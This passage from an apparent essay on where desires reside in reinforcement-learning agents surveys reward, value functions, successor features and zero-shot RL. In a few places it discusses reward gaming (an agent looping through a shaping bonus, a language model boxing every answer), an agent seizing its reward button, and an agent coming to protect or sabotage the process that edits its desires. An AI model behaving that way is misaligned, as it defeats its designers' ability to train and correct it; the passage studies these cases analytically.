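Reward calculations also include things that nobody wants for their own sake. If the robot learns too slowly, a designer might add a reward of 0.1 for reaching the doorway. With a discount rate of 0.99, stepping in and out of the doorway forever to collect 0.1 every second step is worth about 5, whereas the mug is worth at most 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of failure, in which the agent endlessly repeats a step that was only supposed to help. Evolution may also have led animals to find means rewarding as well as ends, because reward functions evolved in simulations often reward both, which speeds up learning. So even with a complete copy of the reward calculation, we couldn't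 tell which of the things it rewards are ends.

### Reward as a cause of desire

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes what an agent wants but usually isn't what it wants. Suppose you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led you to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having them.

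Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens routines like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the picture, grab it". The robot might later work out what the button does, but it would have no particular reason to seize the button, because none of its past decisions were about it. Turner asks why we should expect the robot to care about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it trained in.

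Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. We could test the corridor robot by adding a button that gives a reward of 1 with no mug involved. If the robot had never pressed such a button in training, Turner would expect it to drive past the button.

People who train these systems often talk as if reward were the target. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, describes a model that earns some reward for putting its answer in a box and some for being right. On problems that are too hard for it, the model soon boxes every answer while its accuracy stays near zero. The guide explains this by saying that the model optimises whatever the reward measures. Turner could say instead that training strengthened the model's tendency to box answers because reward followed when it did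 so. Both explanations predict the same curves during training. Their predictions would differ if boxing stopped earning reward and the model knew it, since a model that wanted reward would then stop boxing its answers.

Turner argues from how the learning updates work, not from experiments, and the argument doesn't cover every agent. Some algorithms keep a table of values and pass each reward back through the neighbouring states until the values stop changing. With enough exploration, such an agent will find the largest reward available, even if that is a drug on the other side of the world. Turner replies that no real agent explores like that, since trying everything once would soon kill it. A robot that happened to press the button early in training is a harder case, because training could well teach it to press again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can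 foresee how pressing would change it.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely. An agent that scores its plans with the true reward calculation does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. People may fall somewhere between these two kinds of agent. Turner guesses that most of us, if we had to choose between the pleasure of eating pizza and the pizza itself, would choose the pleasure.

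The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Two Notions of a Goal*, accepts that agents don't typically learn to pursue reward as such, but thinks Turner's account is incomplete. An agent has *target states*, which its actions aim at, and a *success metric*, the quantity that the agent, rather than its designer, uses to judge how valuable a state is. Reward is the success metric. An agent that never stops learning needs a common measure of value to weigh the mug it knows about against the chance that an unexplored room holds something better.

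This is a good reason to keep reward in the explanation of how such an agent learns. It is a weaker reason to count reward as the agent's desire, because the robot would weigh the two options using its estimates of future reward. It is also barely relevant to a robot that has finished training, which de Font-Reaulx grants only acts on target states it has already acquired.

### The learned value function

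Pober argues that desires correspond to the learned estimate of value, which is already high before the reward arrives. On the revised reward theory, to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding.

Pober's evidence includes an experiment in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first, the monkeys' dopamine system produced a burst of activity when the juice arrived. After training, the burst came when the light blinked, and the juice no longer caused one because there was nothing left to learn. A desire has to move the monkey to press the lever before it has the juice, and only the prediction of juice comes early enough to do that. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with lasting arrangements of the reward system, not with these bursts. But Pober replies that a lasting desire must still be able to become active when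 the agent needs to act.

Two examples show the difference. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries one out of politeness and loves it. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he bites into it and finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober accepts that this answer is consistent but finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs, and that Homer wanted the chocolate but was disappointed by it.

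On Haas's valuational theory, an organism desires something if it attributes either reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. This includes desires for means to an end, such as grinding coffee beans, which the reward theory leaves out. Haas suggests that philosophers might eventually drop the word "desire" in favour of the two technical terms, reward and expected value.

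Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that desires are predictions, because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober thinks this objection rests on a mistaken idea of what desires must be like. But the objection is hard to dismiss for the corridor robot, because training corrects its value estimates the way evidence corrects a belief.

Whether the agent still uses its value function after training also matters. The trained corridor robot can act without its critic, but AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, uses its value network during play. Butlin points out that this network evaluates possible future positions and makes moves that lead to good ones more likely, without any reward or learning. Butlin is asking which states could be pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which is a separate question from which states are desires. But the network's role in choosing moves also makes it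 a much better candidate for a desire than the robot's discarded critic.

### How value mixes belief with desire

Even when an agent does use its value function, a value is not purely a desire. Let $p$ be the robot's probability that the mug is in the left-hand room and $w$ what the mug is worth to it. Ignoring delays and anything else it might find there, the value of going left is

$$V(\text{left}) = p \times w$$

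A value of 8 could come from a probability of 0.8 and a worth of 10, or from a probability of 0.4 and a worth of 20. In the second case, the robot is half as confident about the mug but wants it twice as much.

The two robots' choices may not reveal how their beliefs and desires differ. Offered a sure 7 instead of the left-hand room, both will refuse, and offered a sure 9, both will accept. Halving the mug's worth doesn't distinguish them either, because both values fall to 4. But if both robots see the mug through the left-hand doorway, their probabilities rise to 1 and their values to 10 and 20, so only the first will accept a sure 15. We can therefore separate belief from desire by changing one while holding the other fixed, provided we already know which one we are changing. Values for several goals can be used in a similar way, as P-learning showed.

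A model-based agent that stores $p$ and $w$ separately can update either one and multiply again. A model-free agent may store only their product, 8. Suppose its estimate is 10 at the last spot before the mug, the mug becomes worthless and the step size is 0.1. The estimate drops to 9 the first time the agent reaches the worthless mug, and falls below 5 only on the seventh. Estimates for spots further back take longer to fall, because the agent updates them only from the estimates for the spots ahead.

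In the meantime, the robot keeps going to the mug, which suggests that it still wants it. But it would also keep going there if it falsely believed that mugs still brought reward. The value of 8 is compatible with both descriptions, and there may be nothing else inside this robot that determines which is right. Psychologists draw a related distinction between habits and goal-directed choice, which they often associate with model-free and model-based learning respectively.

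### Desires defined on a world model

A planning agent needs some way to decide which imagined futures are good. Byrnes observes in *Reward Function Design* that actor-critic systems generally evaluate complex plans using learned estimates rather than the true reward. Training moves the estimates towards the reward, but the two will differ in unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pictures a planning agent of this kind as two parts. The planning part has a world model, attaches desirability to the things in it, such as mugs, doorways and being stuck behind a wall, and picks the plan it finds most desirable. The other part is a simple editing process that responds to the reward. If the agent finds a scenario 10 points desirable and the reward turns out to be −5, the editor lowers the desirability of something. The editor has no model of the world or of what the desires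 mean, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting whatever the agent was just thinking about. The two parts together tend to maximise reward, but only the planning part has desires, and those desires are for things in its world model.

In this picture, desirability comes from two learned quantities: a *reward model*, which predicts the reward on a single step, and the value function, which predicts the total reward to come. The planner needs both. If its imagined robot reaches the mug and the value drops from 1 to 0, the drop could be an error or a sign that the robot has just collected its reward. The planner uses the reward model to distinguish the two cases.

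Some of the agent's desires may be strange. If the agent is sometimes thinking about the reward signal itself when reward arrives, the editor will make that signal a little more desirable too. Byrnes thinks this could explain why most people want to feel good but also want other things. An agent that knows about the editor could come to want to protect it, or to sabotage it before it changes the agent's other desires. The agent's desires may also be inconsistent, since the same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it.

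This candidate comes closest to what we ordinarily mean by a desire, because the state is about the mug, steers action, and combines with separate beliefs about how to get there. One weakness is that Byrnes counts as a desire anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, which includes both a smoker's craving and a settled wish to quit. The second is that the value function is still part of the desirability score, so the score still mixes worth with probability.

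A variant of the model separates beliefs and desires better. When a person thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned part of the brain predicts that the plan involves salt, and a simpler, older part evaluates how good salt would be given what the body currently needs. The prediction can be wrong about the cracker, and the need for salt determines how much weight the prediction gets.

### Dispositions spread through the policy

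None of this helps with a robot whose developers kept only the policy. If that robot wants anything, its desire has to be in the network that turns camera images into movements. The action-based theory of desire fits this case, and so does Turner's picture, in which many learned routines each respond to certain situations and together tend to get the rubbish into the bin.

The man with the radios is the obvious difficulty. Butlin gives a similar case, in which someone turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning. Nothing in this person evaluates turning left, or anything that lies to the left. The same is true of a robot that has only learned to turn left after a red flash, and calling its habit a desire would add nothing to our description of it.

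We can test whether the robot has more than a habit by changing what it must do to reach the mug. We can start it at the other end of the building, block its usual door, or move the mug to another place where the robot can see it. If it keeps reaching the mug, "it wants the mug" predicts many movements that we would otherwise have to list one by one. If it fails after every change, it has only a habit. The difference is a matter of degree, and a big enough network could hold a separate habit for each layout we try. The network might also go for mugs in one part of the building and red things in another, in which case there is no single answer to what it wants.

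How the dispositions came about also matters. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. An image classifier learns to output "mug" because that is the correct label, whatever happens as a result, whereas the robot learned to turn left because of what turning left led to. Butlin argues that this sensitivity to what outputs are good for makes reinforcement learners agents, and that the classifier, which lacks it, is not an agent. The argument gives us a reason to look for goals in the policy, but it doesn't establish which goals we will find or that the policy acts for reasons. Elsewhere, Butlin says that only systems that use a model to search ahead act for reasons.

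### Reward as evidence of a hidden value

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a different account of how reward relates to motivation. It begins with two demands on reward that seem to conflict. Reward has to be simple enough for an innate signal to provide it, because it drives learning. It also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

*Nativists* identify reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and bodily harm. This meets the first demand, but it makes science and love mere means to more signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. *Goal-based* views instead identify reward with achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This sounds more like human motivation. But people acquire such goals by learning, and learning already requires something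 to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide. Proving a theorem also plays a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

De Font-Reaulx argues that an agent tries to maximise a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and that reward signals are only evidence about it. The comparison is with depth perception, in which the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away a cup is. That estimate is about the cup's distance, not about the retina.

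In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value of each step. The agent keeps a probability $b_t(\theta)$ for each possibility, given everything it has observed, and averages over them to estimate the value of a state:

$$\hat V_t(s) = \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, V^*_\theta(s)$$

Here $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the best long-run value available from state $s$ if $\theta$ is correct. Suppose the robot is at the mug and thinks reaching it is equally likely to have a basic value of 10 or 2, so its estimate is 6. Its reward sensor reads "high" 80 per cent of the time if the basic value is 10 and 20 per cent of the time if it is 2. After one "high" reading, the estimate rises to $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4$. If the robot then learns that someone had jammed the sensor on "high", its estimate should return to 6, because the reading was not evidence of the basic value.

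This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind wouldn't seize its own reward button. Pressing it would only produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we discount once we know the cause. Reflection can also change the estimate. I may want a doughnut, read that it contains 600 calories, and want it less before taking a bite.

In a small, table-based world, the agent can find the right values by ordinary temporal-difference learning, without doing the full probability calculation, provided the signal is correct on average. This fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if basic value is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar.

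De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever quantity regulates an agent's motivation, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. For example, someone could organise his whole life around holiness even if nothing is holy. The theory therefore doesn't need objective values, but the definition gives us no way to identify basic value in a particular agent.

Most reinforcement-learning systems have no separate part that can be identified as their desire. De Font-Reaulx treats the standard set-up as a special case in which the number the agent learns from is also its target. For the hidden quantity to make a difference, some part of the agent has to represent it separately from that learning signal. Designers could build in such a representation, as in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, where a robot tries to serve a person's goals without knowing at first what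 they are.

The proposal also makes wanting look a lot like believing. If two agents maximise the same basic value, any difference in what they want comes from a difference in their estimates, and evidence could show one of them to be wrong. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* argues against a neighbouring theory that some desires resist evidence more than belief-like accounts imply, and the objection applies here too. Many people read that the doughnut has 600 calories, believe it and want the doughnut just as much. De Font-Reaulx could compare this desire to an illusion that persists after we know it is false, but people do eat the doughnut, whereas they don't usually act on illusions they know to be false.

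### Can belief and desire be separated at all?

All these accounts assume that an agent's picture of the world is separate from what it wants. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in people, some values are part of that picture. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer sees anything wrong with mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values what she has disavowed.

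In reinforcement learning, an agent's *state space* is the way it divides the world into situations and options to consider. Aronowitz agrees that for some artificial agents, the state space only reflects the reward. A robot designed to trim a hedge maze needs to represent the height of the hedges, while one designed to walk through it needs only a floor plan. If we knew the reward, the mazes and how much computation different state spaces require, we could work out the best state space for each robot, and we would learn nothing new from it about what the robot values.

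Human state spaces also come from language, culture and old memories, and they don't update every time a person's values change. French speakers, for example, are more likely than German speakers to see a new event begin when someone changes direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. A robot might come closer to Masha's situation if its developers trained it to collect mugs, then retrained it to collect balls, and it still sorted everything it saw into mugs and non-mugs. It is debatable whether that leftover habit is a value or just an outdated way of seeing, since the habit would matter only if it changed what the robot did.

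Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and reject the idea of starting with a state description and attaching a separate reward function. In their framework, a goal is a ranking of patterns of experience, and two patterns belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally. The goal therefore determines the states before anyone assigns values to them. They call these *telic states*, from the Greek for "end". If there are six routes from your home to the park and all you want is to reach the park, the six routes form one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the routes that don't.

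The example shows that an agent's goals can determine which differences it represents, but not that the agent has no underlying beliefs. To sort the routes, you have to know which ones pass the café, and you could be wrong about that however much you want coffee. The formal theory also allows for beliefs, because Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what each policy will lead to. They expect agents built this way to learn long tasks with rare rewards faster than ordinary reinforcement learners, but this is so far a prediction.

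A more radical proposal comes from *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. It can do this by changing a prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. Some proponents conclude that a desire is just a prediction that the brain acts to make true. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and pressing the lever fulfils that expectation.

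Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. If my hand is by my side and I want it to be on a mug, a single prediction can represent where my hand is or where I want it, but not both. Predictive-processing theories address this with *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction compared with incoming evidence. On these theories, my brain moves my hand by giving a high weight to the prediction "my hand is on the mug" and a low weight to sensory evidence that it isn't. But people can watch their hand as it moves and correct it if something knocks it off course, which they couldn't do if they were ignoring the evidence of where it was.

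Addiction is another problem for the single-state view. Some people with an addiction expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is easy to describe with separate states for what is likely and what is wanted.

Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to the claim that no level does. They also think predictive processing could restore the distinction. Some newer models make one set of predictions about the state of the world and another about the actions the agent could take, and theorists could treat the first as beliefs and the second as desires. No theorist had done this when Yon and colleagues wrote, and it would mean giving up the hope of explaining everything an agent does with a single kind of state.

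## Can an agent be handed a new desire as an input?

If the developers of the corridor robot wanted it to fetch balls instead of mugs, they would have to retrain it, because whatever desire it has is spread through a network that nobody designed to hold one. Other agents have a separate input for the goal, which their designers can change without changing what the agent has learned about the building. This input comes close to what we asked of a desire, since it steers the agent before the agent reaches anything and combines with what the agent knows about the world. But the network responds to the input only because it was trained to, and that training didn't cover the new goal.

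### Goals as an extra input

A goal-conditioned policy takes in the state $s$ and a goal description $g$, which might be map coordinates, a picture of the desired scene or a list of numbers. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to the value function in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. Their network $V(s,g)$ estimates how good state $s$ is for reaching goal $g$. Rewards work as they did for the mug, so the correct output three steps from any goal room is again 0.81.

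The simplest network of this kind joins the state and the goal into one long input. Schaul and colleagues got much faster learning from a network with two branches. One turns the state into a short list of numbers, $e(s)$, and the other does the same for the goal, giving $f(g)$. The value is the sum of the products of matching entries:

$$V(s,g) \approx e(s)^\top f(g)$$

To train it, they put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then found a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, so that the dot product of a state's list and a goal's list reproduced the value in the table. Finally, they trained one branch to produce the list for a given state and the other to produce the list for a given goal.

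An agent without a table of correct values can learn from its own steps. After moving from $s$ to $s'$, it picks a goal at random and updates its estimate for that goal:

$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,g) + \alpha\left[\,r_g + \gamma_g \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\,\right]$$

Here $r_g$ is 1 if the step reached $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_g$ drops to 0 on arrival. The robot can therefore learn about both rooms from one step to the left, even if it was heading for only one of them.

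The researchers tested new goals in two ways. In a small grid world with deadly lava, they trained the network with a random half of the positions as goals, and it gave useful policies for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it on goals from three rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The network had met states in the fourth room during training, though never as goals. Because its state and goal branches shared features, what it had learned about those states could partly carry over when they became goals.

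This kind of generalisation requires that goals calling for similar behaviour have similar descriptions, and that the training goals surround the new one. If the robot's goals were described by arbitrary serial numbers, it would learn nothing about mug 51 from training on mugs 1 to 50.

How the network encodes goals also matters. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent trained without any rewards. Its critic learns to tell states that really followed an action from states picked at random, and its actor chooses actions whose predicted future matches the goal. The researchers showed that the agent heads for states that its network encodes as similar to the goal, even when those states are far from it. If the goal isn't there, further training makes the network encode the explored states as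 less similar to it, so the agent searches elsewhere. After the agent finds the goal, the network comes to encode the states along the successful path as more similar to it. Early in training, then, the input "red mug" might send our robot to whatever its network happens to encode in a similar way.

### Goals as weights on features

Another design describes a goal by how much the agent should care about each of several things. Let $\phi$ be a list of features of a single step, such as the number of apples and pears the agent picks up, and let $w$ be a list of weights. The reward for the step is the weighted sum of the features, $r = \phi^\top w$. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) calls each weight a "preference" towards its feature. For example, an animal's weight on water would rise as it gets thirsty.

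Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, substituted this sum into the definition of value. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the expectation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_{t+1}^\top w + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2}^\top w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i \phi_{t+1+i}\right]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

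The list $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the *successor features*. Each entry predicts how much of one feature the agent will encounter if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later encounters discounted. These predictions obey a Bellman equation of their own,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(S_{t+1}, \pi(S_{t+1}))\,\right]$$

so the agent can learn them with any ordinary method for learning values, treating apples and pears as if each were a reward.

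Suppose an agent has learned policy A, which collects apples, and policy B, which collects pears. It stands at a fork and has these predictions for (apples, pears), leaving discounting aside:

| Policy followed afterwards | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |

Now we give the agent a new desire, "apples good, pears bad", with weights $(1,-1)$. Under policy A, left scores $5 - 1 = 4$ and right scores $2 - 2 = 0$. Under policy B, left scores $-1$ and right scores $-4$. The best score for left is 4 and the best for right is 0, so the agent goes left without further training.

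Barreto and colleagues call this rule *generalised policy improvement*. The agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

The agent applies the rule again at every step, so it can act on A's predictions at one fork and B's at the next. If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy provably does at least as well on the new task as every stored policy. If the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

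In the previous section, a value of 8 could come from a confident belief or a strong desire. This design addresses that problem by storing the predictions and the weights separately, so we can change the weights alone. But the predictions still reflect the agent's old desires as well as its beliefs about the world. They describe what will happen if the agent follows policy A, which it learned when it wanted apples, and this limits what it can do to satisfy a new desire.

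Barreto and colleagues also bounded how far the agent can fall short of the best policy for the new weights. If the predictions are exact, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;\phi_{\max}\;\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of the tasks it has already solved and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the feature list can have. The agent should do well if it has solved a similar task before. The bound can be very loose, however. The new weights $(1,-1)$ are at a distance of 1 from the apple task's $(1,0)$. If the agent picks up at most one fruit per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound allows a loss of 20, but returns can only range from −10 to 10, so it rules out nothing.

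In practice, the method did better than that. In a simulated maze, the values of three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of another method that also reused old policies. A simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others as it learned. But the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so they already covered every goal in the test.

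Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, tested an agent in a three-dimensional room that it saw only through a camera. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task assigned a reward to each type of object. The agent had met only positive rewards in training, yet it performed well almost at once on new tasks that penalised some objects. On some tasks, agents that learned the task by ordinary reinforcement learning eventually matched or outperformed it.

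### Desires that the weights or the policies cannot handle

Suppose the agent at the fork wants matched pairs, each made of one apple and one pear. If the predictions are exact counts, going right and following A yields two pairs, while every other option yields one. Yet no positive weights give that option the highest score, because for (2, 2) to beat (5, 1), a pear must be worth more than three apples, and for it to beat (1, 5), an apple must be worth more than three pears, which can't both be true.

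The value of a pear depends on what is already in the basket. A designer could account for this by recording the basket's contents in the state and adding a feature for completing a pair. Any reward can be written as a weighted sum of features if the reward itself is one of them. But the designer has to add these features before the agent learns its predictions, so this solution doesn't work for a desire that nobody foresaw.

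Small departures from the desires used in training may do little harm. The 2018 experiments included an agent whose training tasks could represent only desires that valued the third and fourth object types in the list equally (hats and balloons, for example). On new tasks that valued those two types differently, its performance dropped in some cases, but usually not by much.

An agent can also have suitable weights but no suitable policy. Suppose A had learned to avoid apples and B to avoid pears, in a world where standing still avoids both. Both policies would stand still. If we then asked for apples, with weights $(1,0)$, the request would be well formed, but the agent would have no stored policy that gathers fruit. The 2018 paper uses this kind of case to show that a set of tasks can cover every reward of interest without producing a useful set of policies.

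### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

A single network can learn a whole family of policies instead of storing only a few. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) combined successor features with the universal value function's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. The network takes a task vector $z$ as input and predicts the successor features of the policy suited to $z$.

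In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) set a stricter standard. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first learns about its environment without any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must act well without further learning or planning.

Successor features can meet this standard only if somebody chooses good features. For a robot in a maze, the coordinates $(x,y)$ are not enough, because a weighted sum $ax + by$ always grows in one direction. Such a reward can express "go as far north-east as possible" but not "stop at this spot". On a circular track, the cosine and sine of the robot's angle $\theta$ are enough for any destination. If the destination is at angle $\theta_g$, the weights $(\cos\theta_g, \sin\theta_g)$ give a reward of $\cos(\theta - \theta_g)$, which is highest at the destination.

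*Forward-backward representations* learn the features and the predictions together. They start from the *successor measure*, a discounted count of future visits to each state:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s,a,\pi)$$

If the robot is three steps from the left-hand room and the attempt ends there, its entry for that room is 0.81. Multiplying each entry by the reward at that state and adding up gives the value of any reward function. The full table would be enormous, so the method approximates it with two networks:

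$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that $F$ summarises the futures that may follow an action, while $B$ summarises the possible routes to a state. Putting the approximation into the formula for value gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[\,r(s')\,B(s')\,\right]$$

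In training, the agent draws task vectors at random and learns for each one a policy that picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. It also adjusts $F$ and $B$ so that the visits they predict from one step agree with those they predict from the next. When the agent is given a real reward function, it calculates $z_r$ as an average and uses it as $z$. If the goal is a single state $g$, the task vector is $B(g)$.

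With perfect networks, the policy would be optimal for any reward the task vector could describe. In a continuous world, a vector of 50 numbers can describe only a 50-dimensional family of rewards. Touati and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks with simulated walkers, runners and mazes. It averaged 81 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the task's rewards. The best of the ten successor-feature methods reached 74 per cent.

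In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained one policy in simulation, using 40 recordings of human movement to keep its movements humanlike. Users can then give the robot a pose, a reward function or a motion to follow, and it responds without retraining.

In a simulator with fixed physics, a version that saw the complete physical state earned an average return of 299 on reward tasks. The deployable version, which relies on the robot's own sensors, earned 222 when the researchers varied the physics, and 207 in a different simulator. Its average joint-position error rose from 1.10 to 1.47 on poses from a collection of human movements it had not trained on, but it followed whole motions from that collection about as well as familiar ones.

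The task vector supplies only part of the robot's motivation. Training also rewarded the policy for moving like a person and penalised it for things like pushing joints to their limits. The robot therefore pursues each new goal alongside preferences that the user didn't choose and can't switch off through the task vector.

Other recent work concerns how to train these agents. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how forward-backward methods trained on fixed data can make errors when they evaluate actions outside that data. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) returns to the simpler method of learning features by predicting the network's own encoding of the next state. On its own, this method tends to give different states nearly the same encoding. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct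 prevents this and makes the results competitive with those of successor-measure methods.

### What a description of a goal has to express

Many goals, unlike "be at the mug", don't name a target state. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon without getting injured cares about the whole of training as well as the finish line. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) analyses such cases using the distinction between syntax and meaning from linguistics. A reward function is syntax, like a sentence, and its meaning is the preference it expresses between ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the meaning unchanged.

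The usual kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current step, not on the history, and it can't express some preferences. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that in every finite environment, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express.

For instance, suppose a robot passes two forks whose branches rejoin, and we want it to turn the same way at both. Turning left at the second fork must then earn more than turning right if the robot went left at the first, and less if it went right. No reward can meet both conditions unless the robot's state records its first turn.

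Other goal languages can express more. With temporal logic, designers can require that one thing happen before another, or that something never happen. With constrained objectives, they can maximise one quantity while keeping another below a limit, and with risk-sensitive objectives, they can distinguish a safe route from a gamble with the same average return. Some of these require more computation, and Markov rewards remain popular partly because they make values easy to calculate. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the forward-backward approach beyond ordinary rewards.

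Two descriptions can also look different and mean the same thing. In the previous section, a robot with a bonus of 0.1 for reaching a doorway could step in and out of it forever. Abel and Ho discuss a known remedy, which is to also penalise the agent for going back. If entering the doorway adds 0.099 and leaving subtracts 0.1, the two cancel exactly with a discount rate of 0.99. The bonus still encourages the robot to approach the doorway early in training, but the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus.

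We also need to be able to combine goals, not just the behaviours that serve them. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat has two routes to a big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. Averaging the routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning a route.

### Understanding a goal and being able to reach it

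When an agent fails at a new goal, it may have inferred the goal wrongly or it may lack the skill to achieve it. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* by improving how agents infer a goal without changing their policies.

Zero-shot agents usually translate a reward function into a task vector by *least squares*, choosing the vector whose predicted rewards have the smallest average squared error. This can fail badly when the important states are rare. If one location in a thousand has a mug and gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0, then predicting 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001 but leaves the mug out of the goal.

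Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares answer and adjust it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. A penalty keeps the new predictions close to the original ones. Their reasoning rests on a bound on how much return the agent loses by acting on its reading $\hat r$ of the true reward $r$:

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} \le \lVert \Delta M\rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r\rVert_\infty$$

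$\Delta r$ is the error in the reading, and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the states the two policies visit. The loss is zero if either is zero, so an agent can misjudge a mug's value and still do exactly what we want, provided the mistake doesn't change which states the agent visits.

In tests with simulated four-legged robots in a medium-sized maze, the new translation raised a forward-backward agent's success rate from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent, and that of an agent with another kind of learned features from 63.1 to 83.2 per cent. It also improved results on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. In one larger maze, however, the forward-backward agent's success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent. The agents' skills were the same before and after, so the gains are good evidence that many of the original failures came from translating the desire badly.

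Li and colleagues found something similar with their humanoid. When it performed a difficult pose badly, they searched for a better task vector over a few episodes of practice in simulation, without changing the networks. Its performance improved, which shows that the policy could already do the pose better than it had with the original task vector.

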